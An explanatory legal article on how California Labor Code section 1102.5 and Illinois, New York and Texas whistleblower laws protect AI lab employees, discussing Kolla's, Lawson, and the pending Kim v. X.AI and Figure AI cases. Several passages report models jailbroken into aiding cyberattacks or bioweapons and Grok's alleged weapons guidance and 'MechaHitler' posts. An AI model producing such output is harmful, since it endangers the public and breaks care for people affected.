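# How General State Whistleblower Law Protects AI Lab Employees: California Labor Code Section 1102.5 and Its Limits

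## What does California's general whistleblower law protect, and how is a claim proved?

California Labor Code section 1102.5, the state's general whistleblower statute, forbids an employer to fire, demote or otherwise punish an employee for reporting what the employee reasonably believes is a violation of law. Most US employees of frontier AI companies, the few firms that build the most capable models, depend on it if they lose their jobs for reporting misconduct. The Legislature passed the statute in 1984, and nothing in it concerns artificial intelligence. The court decisions that define it come from outside the AI industry.

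The Institute for Law & AI, in *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, called section 1102.5 the most important existing protection for AI lab employees. Most companies that develop frontier models have their headquarters in California, and no federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers as a class. Congress has instead passed separate laws that protect railroad workers, food-company employees, people who report securities violations and people who file workplace-safety complaints. An AI researcher whose concern falls outside those subjects has to look to state law. California added AI-specific protections in SB 53, a 2025 act in force since January 2026, but they cover fewer people than section 1102.5.

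### From government reports to internal ones

The original 1984 statute protected only employees who reported their suspicions to a government or law enforcement agency, as Justice Liu explained in the California Supreme Court's decision in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.* (2023). The same court had observed in a 1998 case that the statute did not protect an employee who told his or her employer first, as the employee in that case had done.

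In 2003, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the Legislature widened the statute. It extended protection to employees who refuse to take part in illegal activity and to employees who blew the whistle in an earlier job, and it added a civil penalty of up to $10,000. It also added section 1102.6 on how each side must prove its case.

In 2013, the Legislature extended section 1102.5 to protect reports made within the company, which is the change that matters most inside an AI lab. Lab employees usually raise a safety concern first with a team lead or in an internal review, long before anyone contacts a regulator. Under the 1984 text, the company could have fired an employee for that internal report without violating the section.

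### What makes a report a protected disclosure

The current wording of California Labor Code *Section 1102.5* (2024) took effect in January 2024. Subdivision (b) is its main provision, and the outcome of a case can depend on any phrase in it.

The person reporting must be an employee. Under a companion provision, section 1106, that term "includes, but is not limited to" people employed by various public bodies. In *Brown v. City of Inglewood* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that an elected official is not an employee and so cannot sue under section 1102.5. Wanda Brown, the elected treasurer of Inglewood, had accused the mayor of approving an overpayment of about $77,000, and alleged that the city then cut her monthly salary from $8,000 to $1,404. Justice Jenkins reasoned that every example in section 1106 is a person "employed by" someone, so the phrase "not limited to" does not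 extend the definition beyond employees.

*Brown* did not concern contractors, but its reasoning gives them little support, and the practitioners' guide *Labor Code § 1102.5, California's Whistleblower Retaliation Law* places independent contractors generally outside the statute. This affects AI labs because they use many outside workers. A self-employed specialist whom a lab hires to probe a model for dangerous behavior probably has no claim, unless the lab has misclassified them. Someone who meets the legal test of an employee is one, whatever the contract calls them. Agency workers are in a better position. Subdivision (i) extends the word "employer" to "client employers", which CalChamber's *Whistleblower Protections* explains includes companies that use staffing agencies. A tester on an agency's payroll is an employee of the agency and may be able to hold the lab liable as well.

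The report must also go to the right recipient. Subdivision (b) covers disclosures to:

- a government or law enforcement agency;
- a person with authority over the employee;
- another employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the violation;
- a public body conducting an investigation, hearing or inquiry, including by testimony.

The agency does not have to be Californian or have any special responsibility for AI. But the list does not include journalists, the public, outside researchers or advocacy groups. An employee who gives a reporter evidence of a crime has not made a protected disclosure under subdivision (b), even if the story is well founded. The list also excludes colleagues without authority over the problem, so a post on a company-wide chat channel is hard to classify, because some of its readers could correct the violation but most could not. Sending the concern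 to a named manager or the compliance office is safer.

An employee who reports to an agency and then talks to the press is still protected for the report to the agency. But the company will say it fired the employee for talking to the press, and the rules of proof described below give it a chance to show that.

The statute also forbids an employer from retaliating because it believes an employee has disclosed information or may disclose it. A lab that dismisses a researcher because it suspects they are about to contact a regulator can be liable even if the researcher had no such plan.

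The employee must also have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows a violation. Liu read this as requiring the belief to be objectively reasonable. The employee must actually hold the belief, and a reasonable person could hold it on the same facts, but it need not be correct. A researcher who reports what looks like a false statement to a regulator does not lose protection just because an investigation later clears the company.

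The belief has to be about a violation of law, however. The statute covers violations of any state or federal statute and any local, state or federal rule or regulation, on any subject, so a lab employee can report securities fraud, an export violation or unpaid overtime on the same footing. It does not cover breaches of company policies, voluntary safety commitments or ethical principles. Its wording also leaves out foreign law, so a breach of the European Union's AI Act would not count unless the same conduct also violated an American rule. Under Liu, complaints that involve only disagreements over discretionary decisions, policy choices or relations between colleagues are excluded. Many disputes between safety researchers and their employers, such as whether a model needs another month of testing, could fit that description. The statute also does not protect a warning about a danger that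 breaks no law.

The last phrase of subdivision (b) extends the protection to disclosures that are part of the employee's job. This matters a great deal for safety staff because, without it, a company could argue that an evaluator who reports a violation found during testing is simply doing their job, and that only people who step outside their role are whistleblowers. The people best placed to see a problem would then have the least protection.

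Even when all these conditions hold, subdivision (g) exempts employers' actions to protect trade secrets and the confidentiality of communications with lawyers. This is a serious limit in an industry where so much technical information is secret.

### Refusing to take part

Subdivision (c) protects an employee who refuses to take part in conduct that would break a statute, rule or regulation, even if the employee reports nothing. For example, if a manager tells an engineer to alter test records before they go to a government agency, and altering them would be illegal, the subdivision protects the engineer for refusing.

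Subdivision (c) omits the phrase "reasonable cause to believe" that appears in subdivision (b). It refers to an activity that *would* result in a violation, which suggests that an employee who refuses an order on a reasonable but mistaken reading of the law takes a larger risk than one who reports it on the same reading. An employee in doubt does better to refuse the order and also report it, by putting the legal objection in writing to a manager, so that subdivision (b) applies too.

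### Telling managers what they already know

Until 2023, employers had a plausible defense against many claims based on internal reports. They could argue that the employee had not "disclosed" anything because the boss already knew. *Kolla's* eliminated that defense.

The employee, identified by the court only as A.C.R., tended bar at a nightclub in Orange County. In April 2014 she complained to the owner that he had not paid her for her previous three shifts. He fired her, threatened to report her to the immigration authorities and told her never to come back. The state Labor Commissioner took up her case and sued. The trial court rejected the whistleblower claim because she had complained to her employer and not to an agency. The Court of Appeal recognized that this ruling rested on an outdated version of the statute, but it also rejected the claim. It reasoned that disclosing information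 means revealing something new, and the owner already knew he had not paid her.

The California Supreme Court reversed, without dissent. Liu pointed out that "disclose" can also mean to make openly known, and that California law often requires people to disclose information the recipient may already have (home sellers must disclose whether the house has an oven). The structure of subdivision (b) supported this reading. It covers reports to people who can "investigate" or "correct" a violation as well as to those who can "discover" one, and a manager can correct a violation they already knew about. The narrower reading would also have left unprotected a second employee who knowingly backs up a colleague's report, even though such corroboration helps investigators and makes a problem harder to conceal.

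*Kolla's* is probably the most useful ruling on the statute for an AI researcher. Managers at a lab will often have seen the same test results as the researcher who complains, and may have approved the decision at issue. After *Kolla's*, the company can no longer defend itself by saying that it already knew about the problem or that others had already raised it. The researcher still has to connect the warning to a violation of law. This was easy for A.C.R. because withholding wages is plainly illegal, but few disputes about model safety are so simple.

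### Proving that the report led to the dismissal

Employers rarely admit to retaliation. They point to poor performance, a reorganization or a breach of policy, and the outcome then turns on who must prove what. Section 1102.6 answers that in two steps:

1. The employee shows by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not, that the protected activity was a *contributing factor* in the employer's action.
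2. The employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence, a considerably higher standard, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

For almost two decades after 2003, many courts ignored section 1102.6 and applied a test from federal discrimination law, named after the 1973 case *McDonnell Douglas v. Green*. Under that test, the employer only has to give a legitimate reason for its action, and the employee must then prove that the reason is a pretext. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.*, Justice Kruger (2022) settled that section 1102.6 applies instead.

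The facts show why the choice of test matters. Wallen Lawson sold PPG's paint through Lowe's stores in Southern California. He said his supervisor had ordered him to mix slow-selling paint in shades customers had not asked for, so that Lowe's would have to sell it at a discount and PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson made two anonymous complaints to the company's ethics hotline and told the supervisor he would not take part. PPG investigated and stopped the practice, but left the supervisor in charge of Lawson's evaluations. Lawson had also been missing his sales targets, and PPG had put him on a performance improvement plan. Some months later it fired him. A federal trial judge applied *McDonnell Douglas* and ruled for PPG because Lawson could not show that PPG's criticisms of his performance were a pretext.

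Under section 1102.6, Lawson did not have to prove that his employer's stated reason was a pretext. As Kruger explained, an employer can have both a genuine reason and a retaliatory reason for a dismissal, and the employee meets the initial burden by showing that the retaliatory reason contributed. Suppose a lab closes a team and lets go a researcher with middling reviews who had recently reported a violation. The old test would require the researcher to prove that the reorganization was a cover story. Under section 1102.6, the researcher only has to show that the report contributed to the decision to let them go. The lab must then prove that it would have made the same decision anyway. The court did not decide whether Lawson should win, but it confirmed that an employer can raise this "same-decision" defense at summary judgment, before any jury hears the case.

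*Han v. Pfizer*, a federal case in the Northern District of California, shows how strong that defense can be. Frank Han was a compliance director at the drug company, according to MLex's *Pfizer wins effort to dismiss much of former compliance director's whistleblower lawsuit* (2023). He reported suspected illegal activity internally, repeated his concerns when his supervisor gave him a notice of underperformance, and later lost his job. Pfizer argued that finding compliance risks was simply Han's job. The court rejected that argument, as the job-duties clause requires, and found enough evidence of protected activity for the claim to proceed on that point. But Han still lost the case. The law firm Proskauer, in *California Federal Court Grants Employer Summary Judgment Despite Protected Whistleblowing* (2026), attributed the result to years of documented criticism that began before he reported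 anything and repeated the same feedback across evaluations.

That is one trial court's ruling on an unusually full record. Proskauer concluded from it that employers should document performance problems early. For an employee, this means that good reviews from before the report are valuable evidence, and that criticism that first appears after the report supports the employer's defense much less than criticism with a long history.

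The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 497* (2023) created a rebuttable presumption for employees who are punished within 90 days of protected activity. Courts presume that the punishment was retaliation for that activity until the employer offers evidence of another reason. *Labor Code § 1102.5, California's Whistleblower Retaliation Law* places this presumption in section 1102.5, but the enacted text puts it in the equal-pay law and in section 98.6, a broader ban on retaliation. Section 98.6 covers conduct that section 1102.5 protects, so a whistleblower can use the presumption by suing under both sections. If a lab waits four months to retaliate, the presumption does not apply, but the ordinary two-step rule still does.

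### Remedies and deadlines

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages. The state's model jury form, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. VF-4602. Whistleblower Protection* (2015), has lines for past and future economic loss, including lost earnings, and for mental suffering. Punitive damages are possible if the employer acted with malice, oppression or fraud. Section 98.6 adds a right to reinstatement and lost wages, and it also applies to job applicants. That could matter in a field where a small number of labs hire from one another, because a company that turns down a candidate for reporting a previous employer could face a claim.

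The employer may also have to pay a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation. Before 2024, only corporations and limited liability companies had to pay it, and the money went to the state. Under the 2023 amendment, every employer is liable and the employee receives the money. For a senior AI researcher with valuable company stock, $10,000 is small compared with the lost earnings.

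The court may also order the employer to pay the attorney's fees of an employee who wins, which often decides whether a lawyer will take the case. An employee who proves retaliation but loses on the same-decision defense does not count as having won. In *Lampkin v. County of Los Angeles* (2025), summarized in Hanson Bridgett's *2026 California Labor & Employment Update*, a jury found that retaliation contributed to the county's actions but that the county would have acted the same way regardless. The employee received no damages, and the Court of Appeal took away a substantial award of fees and costs.

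An employee has three years from the retaliation to sue and does not have to go to an agency first. A complaint to the Labor Commissioner, who can investigate without a lawsuit, is due within one year. That route costs less, but a state report found that just over 90% of retaliation complaints to the Commissioner had ended in dismissal, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 497 (Smallwood-Cuevas)* (2023). The bill's author cited that figure and proposed the 90-day presumption largely in response to it. The figure covers retaliation complaints of every kind and predates the presumption.

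## Is a warning about AI danger protected if no law has been broken?

Section 1102.5 does not protect a warning about AI danger if no law has been broken, however serious the danger. A lab employee's protection therefore depends on how convincingly they can tie the danger to an existing law.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind objected to this in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They called ordinary whistleblower protections "insufficient because they focus on illegal activity" and wrote that many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to set up anonymous channels for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and not to punish employees who went public after those channels failed. Six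 of the thirteen signed anonymously, four of them while still working at OpenAI.

A year later, Bullock and Arnold (2025), two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, made the legal argument in more detail in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*. They argued that law tends to lag behind new technology, and gave the file-sharing service Napster as an example. When Napster appeared in 1999, nobody could be sure whether it was legal. By the time courts had decided, new services with slightly different technology had replaced it, and the Supreme Court did not resolve their status until 2005. An employee who sees a danger during such a period may have no clear violation to report.

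### Which law does a dangerous release break?

Bullock and Arnold illustrate the gap with a hypothetical case. A company trains a model that beats its competitors on many benchmarks. A routine safety evaluation shows that users who bypass the model's safeguards (jailbreaking) could make it plan and carry out cyberattacks. The evaluators think these attacks could cripple critical infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. The company is under pressure to compete, so it adds safeguards that its employees consider easy to bypass, releases the model and publicly misrepresents the test results. An employee confidentially reports the real results to a government agency, and the company fires the employee.

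Training the model breaks no law. When Bullock and Arnold were writing in mid-2025, no US statute required a company to get permission before building a model with such abilities, or to report its test results to the government. SB 53 has since added some duties for the largest developers.

The release is harder to classify. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who break into computers or damage them. A person who helps them is generally guilty only if they intend the crime to happen, and a lab that sells a general-purpose model and would prefer that nobody misused it does not have that intent. Bullock and Arnold accept that a prosecutor might successfully prosecute the company after a disaster, because some federal criminal laws are very broad. But they consider the illegality of the company's conduct "highly uncertain", and the employee in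 their example has to report before any disaster.

Product liability law does not solve the problem either. Judges made most of it, but section 1102.5 requires a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. California's Civil Code does contain a general duty of care, but it makes people responsible for injuries they have caused, so it is hard to say that a company has violated it before anyone is hurt. A smaller obstacle is *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), in which the California Supreme Court restated the rule that manufacturers must ensure the safety of their products and are liable for injuries that defects cause. The court refused to extend that liability to injuries caused by other companies' products that customers might foreseeably use alongside the defendant's. A lab could cite the decision by analogy if an attacker combined its model with other hacking tools.

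Courts are still deciding how far developers are liable for what users do with their models. According to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*, a federal judge in California ruled in September 2026 that xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, must keep defending a proposed class action by women whom Grok users had depicted in sexual deepfakes. The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether xAI is liable. If such suits succeed under a statute, employees who warn about similar outputs will have a law to cite.

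The false statements about the test results are the part of the example most likely to be illegal. Federal law and California's consumer statutes both forbid deceptive business practices. If the company told investors the same thing, it may also have committed securities fraud. In TechTarget's *Catastrophic AI risks highlight need for whistleblower laws*, Geoffrey Rapp, a law professor at the University of Toledo, said that federal law might protect an employee who reports that the company lied to investors about its AI risks, even if it doesn't protect one who raises the risks themselves.

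Bullock and Arnold doubt that the employee in their example would have any legal recourse. That seems too pessimistic for California on these facts. Section 1102.5 requires only a reasonable belief in a violation, and an employee who has seen the real test results has good grounds to believe that the published account is deceptive. Much would depend on whether the employee reported a probable violation, such as "our public statement about the cyber tests is false," or only a danger, such as "this model is too dangerous to release."

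The Institute for Law & AI gives a second example, in which the company makes no false statement. Testing shows that its model, with a little jailbreaking, can give extremely effective help to someone making a biological weapon, and the company deploys it anyway. Unless the deployment itself broke some law, section 1102.5 would not protect an employee who told the government. Oddly, an employee therefore has less protection at a company that is open about releasing a dangerous model than at one that lies about it.

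### Kim v. X.AI

A pending lawsuit will test how far employees can gain protection for safety warnings by linking them to existing laws. Devin Kim, a former engineer at xAI, sued the company and its parent, SpaceX, in Santa Clara County on June 9, 2026. xAI had dismissed him in September 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so he relies on the general whistleblower law. The account below comes from his complaint, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Devin Kim vs. X.AI Corp. and Space Exploration Technologies Corp* (2026), and no court has made findings on it.

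Kim joined xAI in April 2024, and Jimmy Ba, a co-founder, became his manager that December. The same month, Kim complained to Ba and to Dan Hendrycks, the company's safety adviser, that xAI was putting too few resources into safety. In January 2025 he warned them that Grok could give usable guidance on making bombs or biological weapons. He raised the danger again in July with the head of a research team, and proposed strengthening biological-risk evaluations and training Grok to refuse dangerous questions. According to Kim, Ba responded to such concerns by saying that "AI safety is useless."

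Kim also warned about bias. In June 2025 he and Hendrycks began studying Grok's political leanings and its treatment of different racial groups, and he told Ba that the model was biased. On July 8, Grok praised Hitler on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". Kim then moved to the safety team full time. In August he sent the legal department a written report on discrimination in the model, and he later presented his findings to the head of legal and to Elon Musk.

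On September 15, Ba told Kim that the safety project was "not working out" and fired him. Kim had updated Musk on the project three days earlier, and a demonstration was planned for shortly after the meeting. Hendrycks joined the meeting by phone and objected. He later told Kim that Ba had kept changing the reason for the dismissal.

If Kim's account is accurate, several parts of his claim look strong. Ba was his supervisor, and a company's head of legal can normally investigate violations, so Kim reported to people the statute covers. He was dismissed only weeks after his written report, and shifting explanations are useful evidence of retaliation. The difficult question is whether he disclosed a violation of law. The complaint names four laws.

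**The federal explosives statute.** Section 842(p) of Title 18 makes it a crime to give someone information about making or using explosives or weapons of mass destruction, knowing that the person intends to use it for a federal crime of violence. It binds companies as well as individuals. The complaint refers to users whose violent intentions xAI "knew or had reason to know", but the subsection it cites requires actual knowledge of the particular recipient's intent. A developer that knows some unidentified user might ask for a bomb recipe probably does not meet that standard. A report that Grok had given instructions to a user who had announced a violent plan, and that managers had seen the exchange and let it continue, would be much stronger, but the complaint describes no such incident.

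**Government Code section 11549.63.** This provision states that nobody "should be discriminated against" in the design or use of AI systems, and that generative AI calls for "proactive guardrails" against risks including bioterrorism and cyberattacks. The passage Kim quotes closely matches his concerns, but it is a statement of principle that requires nothing of companies and sets no penalty. It is also part of a 2024 act mainly about state agencies' use of generative AI. xAI can therefore argue that nobody can violate it. A civil-rights statute that binds private companies would have given the bias warnings a firmer basis, but the complaint doesn't cite one.

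**The Unfair Competition Law** forbids "unlawful, unfair, or fraudulent" business practices. Steptoe's *California's Unfair Competition Law* explains that it prohibits any unfair practice, so a practice can violate it without breaking another law. In theory, a reckless release would therefore violate the statute. A court may hesitate to accept this, because almost any complaint about a company's conduct would then qualify under section 1102.5, and the requirement of a violation would mean little.

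**The Consumers Legal Remedies Act.** Steptoe notes that, unlike the Unfair Competition Law, this act requires a plaintiff to prove that the business broke one of its specific prohibitions. Kim cites the ban on claiming that a product has qualities it lacks, and says he believed xAI was misrepresenting Grok to consumers as safe and unbiased. Of the four laws, this one imposes the clearest duty on a developer. The weakness in his claim is that the warnings the complaint recounts are all about the model's behavior, and none is about what xAI told its customers. Kim will need evidence, such as emails from the time, that he had misleading claims in mind and made this known.

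The weapons warnings also have a timing problem. According to the complaint, Kim warned that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts". This is a prediction, but section 1102.5(b) protects information that discloses a violation. In *Rope v. Auto-Chlor System* (2013), an employee asked for paid leave to donate a kidney to his sister, and his employer fired him two days before the statute entitling him to that leave took effect on January 1, 2011. A California appeals court rejected his whistleblower claim because the employer could not yet have violated the statute, but the court let him pursue a discrimination claim.

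xAI can cite *Rope* for the idea that an expected violation is not enough. The wording of section 1102.5 gives it some support, because the subdivision on refusals covers conduct that "would result" in a violation and the subdivision on reports has no such phrase. Kim can answer that the explosives statute was in force the whole time, unlike the leave statute in *Rope*. He can also argue that the Legislature protected internal reports so that managers could correct problems early, and that a rule requiring employees to wait for the crime would defeat that purpose. A court could accept either argument.

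His bias findings largely avoid the timing problem, since he says the latest Grok model was already discriminating against certain racial groups. But no law clearly prohibits what he describes. Even the "MechaHitler" episode, the best-known event in the complaint, probably broke no law, because hateful speech is mostly legal in the United States.

The complaint also alleges that in August 2025 Ba misrepresented a coding model to avoid testing that European law required, until Musk intervened. That conduct would more plainly have broken rules, but section 1102.5 does not cover foreign law, and the complaint does not say that Kim reported the incident.

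xAI could also use Kim's own account of Musk's role. Kim says that Musk wanted proper safety testing and that Ba ignored his directives. A lawyer for xAI could describe this as a disagreement between an engineer and his manager about priorities, which the statute does not cover. Disobeying Musk is not in itself a violation of law.

xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Kim is now president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit organization. By early December 2026, news outlets had reported no ruling in the case and no order sending it to private arbitration. Arbitration has been an issue in other suits against SpaceX. In November 2026 a federal appeals court let eight former employees stay in court, as Law360's *9th Circ. Says SpaceX Firing Fight Can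 Stay Out Of Arbitration* reported, but their case involved sexual harassment, which federal law exempts from forced arbitration. Kim alleges no harassment, so that exemption would not help him if he had signed an arbitration agreement.

### When the danger is to workers

A warning about AI danger is much easier to link to a law when the danger is physical and inside the workplace, as Robert Gruendel's case against Figure AI shows. Gruendel was head of product safety at the California company, which builds humanoid robots. He sued in federal court in Northern California on November 21, 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

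Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* describes Gruendel's allegations. He says he found no formal safety procedures and no incident reporting system when he arrived. In July 2025 he measured how hard one of the robots could hit, and calculated that it produced more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult skull. The next day he received a $10,000 raise. He told the chief executive that the robot could cause severe permanent injuries, and told the chief engineer to move staff away from the machines. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator next to an employee, leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in its steel door.

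Figure dismissed him on September 2, citing a "change in direction", according to DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's summary of the complaint. A Figure spokesperson later told CNBC that the company had fired him for poor performance and would discredit his "falsehoods" in court. As with Kim's case, news outlets had reported no ruling by early December 2026.

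Gruendel can rely on workplace safety law instead of an AI statute. California requires every employer to provide a safe workplace and keep a written injury prevention program. Because the law forbids exposing workers to a hazard as well as injuring them, an uncontrolled robot near staff can be a violation before it hurts anyone. Gruendel therefore mostly avoids the timing problem in Kim's case.

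Labor Code section 6310, part of workplace-safety law, also bans retaliation. San Diego County's *Workplace Safety and Health* explains that the section covers reports of workplace hazards as well as violations. An employee therefore does not have to identify a broken rule. DDG lists claims under sections 1102.5 and 98.6 and a public-policy claim, but none under section 6310.

Some of Gruendel's other warnings are harder to connect to workplace-safety law. He worried about putting the robots in people's homes, where workplace law does not protect the residents. He also objected when the company weakened a safety plan it had shown to investors, and said this "could be interpreted as fraudulent", which ties that warning to securities law. Workplace-safety law will be of little use to most staff at companies that build language models. If a chatbot helps a stranger make a pathogen, for example,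 the danger is to the public, not the lab's employees.

### The public-policy claim

An employee whose case falls outside section 1102.5 may still have a public-policy claim, which California judges created for employees whose dismissal violates a fundamental public policy. This claim covers only dismissal, so a demoted researcher cannot bring one.

The California Supreme Court's *Green v. Ralee Engineering Co* (1998) is the leading case on where such a policy can come from. Richard Green was a veteran inspector at a company that made parts for passenger aircraft. He said the company fired him for repeatedly complaining that it was shipping defective parts and altering inspection records (California Court of Appeal, *Green v. Ralee Engineering Co*, 1997). Section 1102.5 did not yet cover internal complaints like his.

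Earlier decisions had required the policy to rest on a constitution or a statute, so that judges would not enforce their own preferences and employers would know what to expect. The court held that the federal regulations on aircraft parts were enough because they were "tethered to" statutory provisions. A statute authorized them, and they served the legislative purpose of keeping commercial aviation safe. Two of the seven justices dissented. Green did not have to prove that the company had broken the regulations, as long as he had reasonable grounds to suspect it.

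Lawyers disagree about how much this helps AI employees. Stephen Kohn, who represents whistleblowers, told TechTarget in 2024 that about 45 states recognize some version of the claim, and that it should cover an employee with a valid concern that an AI system could have a catastrophic impact. *Green* makes that doubtful in California. The plaintiff in that case could point to detailed regulations on aircraft parts and inspections, but an employee who warns about a model's ability to help with cyberattacks usually has nothing comparable. The Institute for Law & AI says that employees often cannot predict, even with a lawyer's help, whether a court will apply the doctrine, which makes it a poor basis for deciding whether to speak up.

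Kim pleads the claim in two ways. The first relies on the policy behind section 1102.5 and probably succeeds or fails with his main claim. The second relies on section 11549.63, the state's declaration about AI guardrails. That section may support this claim better than it supports his whistleblower count, because the claim depends on public policy and the Legislature has put this policy in a statute. But California courts have mostly allowed the claim where an employee refused to break a law, performed a legal duty, exercised a legal right or reported a violation, and a general call for guardrails doesn't fit easily into any of these categories. If a court accepted Kim's argument, an AI company in California could be liable for firing an employee who had warned about bioterrorism or cyberattack risks, even if the company had broken no specific rule.

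## How much depends on the employee's state and on the contract they signed?

The law of the state where an employee works generally applies, so two people on the same project can have quite different rights. In Illinois or New York, a researcher fired for warning about a danger that breaks no law may be able to sue under a statute. In California, the same researcher would have to rely on the uncertain public-policy claim, and in Texas they would have almost no claim. Contracts and trade-secret law also restrict what employees in any of these states can safely disclose.

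### Illinois and New York

Section 15 of the Illinois Whistleblower Act, *Retaliation for certain disclosures prohibited*, protects employees who have a "good faith belief" that their employer's activity, policy or practice breaks a state or federal law or "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". The danger standard applies even if no one has broken a law. An employee who reports the open release of a model that helps people make biological weapons could therefore have a claim in Illinois that section 1102.5 does not provide.

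Until 2025, the Illinois statute covered only violations of law, and only disclosures to government agencies or in official proceedings. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0867* extended it to cover disclosures about dangers and reports to supervisors, principal officers and board members. It also replaced "reasonable cause to believe" with "good faith belief". The act does not define the new phrase, but the change suggests that an honest belief is enough even if a judge finds it unreasonable. That could help a researcher whose view of AI risk is unusual in the field.

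Illinois protects refusals less broadly than reports. An engineer who refuses to take part in something is protected only if they believe in good faith that it would break the law. Refusing to work on a dangerous but lawful release is therefore riskier than reporting it.

The statute also refers to a practice that "poses" a danger, in the present tense, which raises the same timing problem as Devin Kim's case against xAI. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB2925* (2025), a bill that stalled in committee, would have expressly covered "past, current, or future activity". Without that wording, an employee who objects before a release may have to argue that the decision to release is already a company policy or practice.

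New York's Labor Law section 740 (New York State Senate, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*) uses almost the same danger standard but requires more than good faith. The employee must "reasonably" believe that the practice "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The employee can report to a supervisor or a public body, a term that includes regulators, police, courts and members of Congress. Like Illinois and California, New York does not list journalists as recipients.

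Before going to a public body, a New York employee must make a good-faith effort to notify a supervisor and give the company a reasonable chance to fix the problem. Exceptions include imminent and serious danger, and cases where the employee reasonably believes that the supervisor would conceal evidence or already knows about the problem and will not act. The last exception may often apply at a lab, because managers have usually seen the same test results.

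New York's law is broader than California's in other respects. Its definition of "employee" includes former employees and self-employed contractors with no employees of their own, so a freelance tester could have a claim. The law also protects people who object to a dangerous practice or refuse to take part in it. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) recommends New York's danger standard as a model for AI legislation and notes that only a few states have such a standard.

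New York judges have applied it cautiously, however. In *Cueto v Jura Pentium Inc* (2025), Nicole Cueto had complained that her manager was coughing at work without a mask, and the company fired her fifteen days later. Justice Goetz of the Supreme Court, New York County, which is a trial court, confirmed that a 2021 amendment, in effect since January 2022, lets an employee rely on a danger without showing a violation of law. But he dismissed the claim because the danger was "too speculative". He distinguished a case from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, before vaccines, in which an employer had let an unmasked visitor into the workplace.

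Goetz also held that breaking the company's own health policies was not a violation of law. A claim based on a lab's breach of its voluntary safety framework would probably fail for the same reason, although the breach could still help show that a danger was real.

### What makes a danger "substantial and specific"

The phrase comes from a 1978 federal statute for federal employees and is now part of what lawyers call the Whistleblower Protection Act. That act does not cover private companies, but decisions under it give the fullest account of what the phrase excludes.

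A Senate report from 1978 gave two examples. An employee of the Environmental Protection Agency who complains that the agency is not doing enough for the environment has no protection. An engineer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission who reports that a reactor's cooling system is inadequate does. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit's *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008) quoted these examples and set out three factors:

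- how likely the harm is, since a danger that could cause harm only under "speculative or improbable conditions" does not qualify;
- how soon it may occur, since harm in the near future counts for much more than harm in the distant future;
- how bad the consequences would be.

The court treated likelihood and timing as bearing on whether a danger is specific, and the consequences as bearing on whether it is substantial.

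Teresa Chambers lost her job as chief of the United States Park Police after telling a reporter and a congressional staff member that her force had too little money. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, dismissed her statements as a disagreement about policy. A court sent the case back because criticism of a policy can also disclose a danger that the policy creates. A later ruling found one of her statements specific enough to disclose such a danger. She had said that accidents had increased on a parkway that often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2011), the board ordered the government to cancel her dismissal.

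An AI researcher's warning that advanced AI might one day escape human control resembles the complaint about the environment. A report that a named model due for release next week helped testers overcome a particular obstacle to making a pathogen is closer to the complaint about the cooling system.

Many serious AI warnings fall between these two. For example, a researcher may think a release has a one-in-a-thousand chance of contributing to an attack that kills a million people. The scale of the harm makes the danger substantial, but under *Chambers* that scale does not clearly make up for the low probability. The researcher's best argument is a comparison to the reactor example, because an inadequate cooling system also causes a disaster only if other things go wrong. State courts do not have to follow *Chambers*, and no reported decision has applied the standard to an AI model.

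### Texas

Texas has no general whistleblower statute for private employees. Texas law has become more important to the AI industry since xAI merged with SpaceX, which is headquartered there. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Massive Merger Has Big Texas Ripples* (2026) valued the deal at $1.25 trillion.

Texas judges have created one narrow exception to the rule that employers can dismiss people at will. In *Sabine Pilot Service, Inc. v. Hauck*, the Supreme Court of Texas allowed employees to sue if their employer fired them for refusing to perform an illegal act. The employee must prove that the refusal was the only reason for the firing, whereas in California an employee need only prove that protected activity contributed to it.

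The exception does not cover reports. In *Austin v. HealthTrust, Inc.*, the Supreme Court of Texas ruled in 1998 against an emergency-room nurse named Austin. She said her hospital had fired her for reporting a colleague who seemed to be on drugs and was giving patients prescription medicine without a doctor's approval. Austin asked the court to protect reports of conduct with "a probable adverse effect upon the public", a kind of danger standard. The court refused, noting that legislators had considered but not passed a bill with nearly the same wording in 1995, and that Texas already had separate statutes for groups such as nurses, physicians and public employees. None of the statutes it listed would cover a warning about an AI model's danger to the public.

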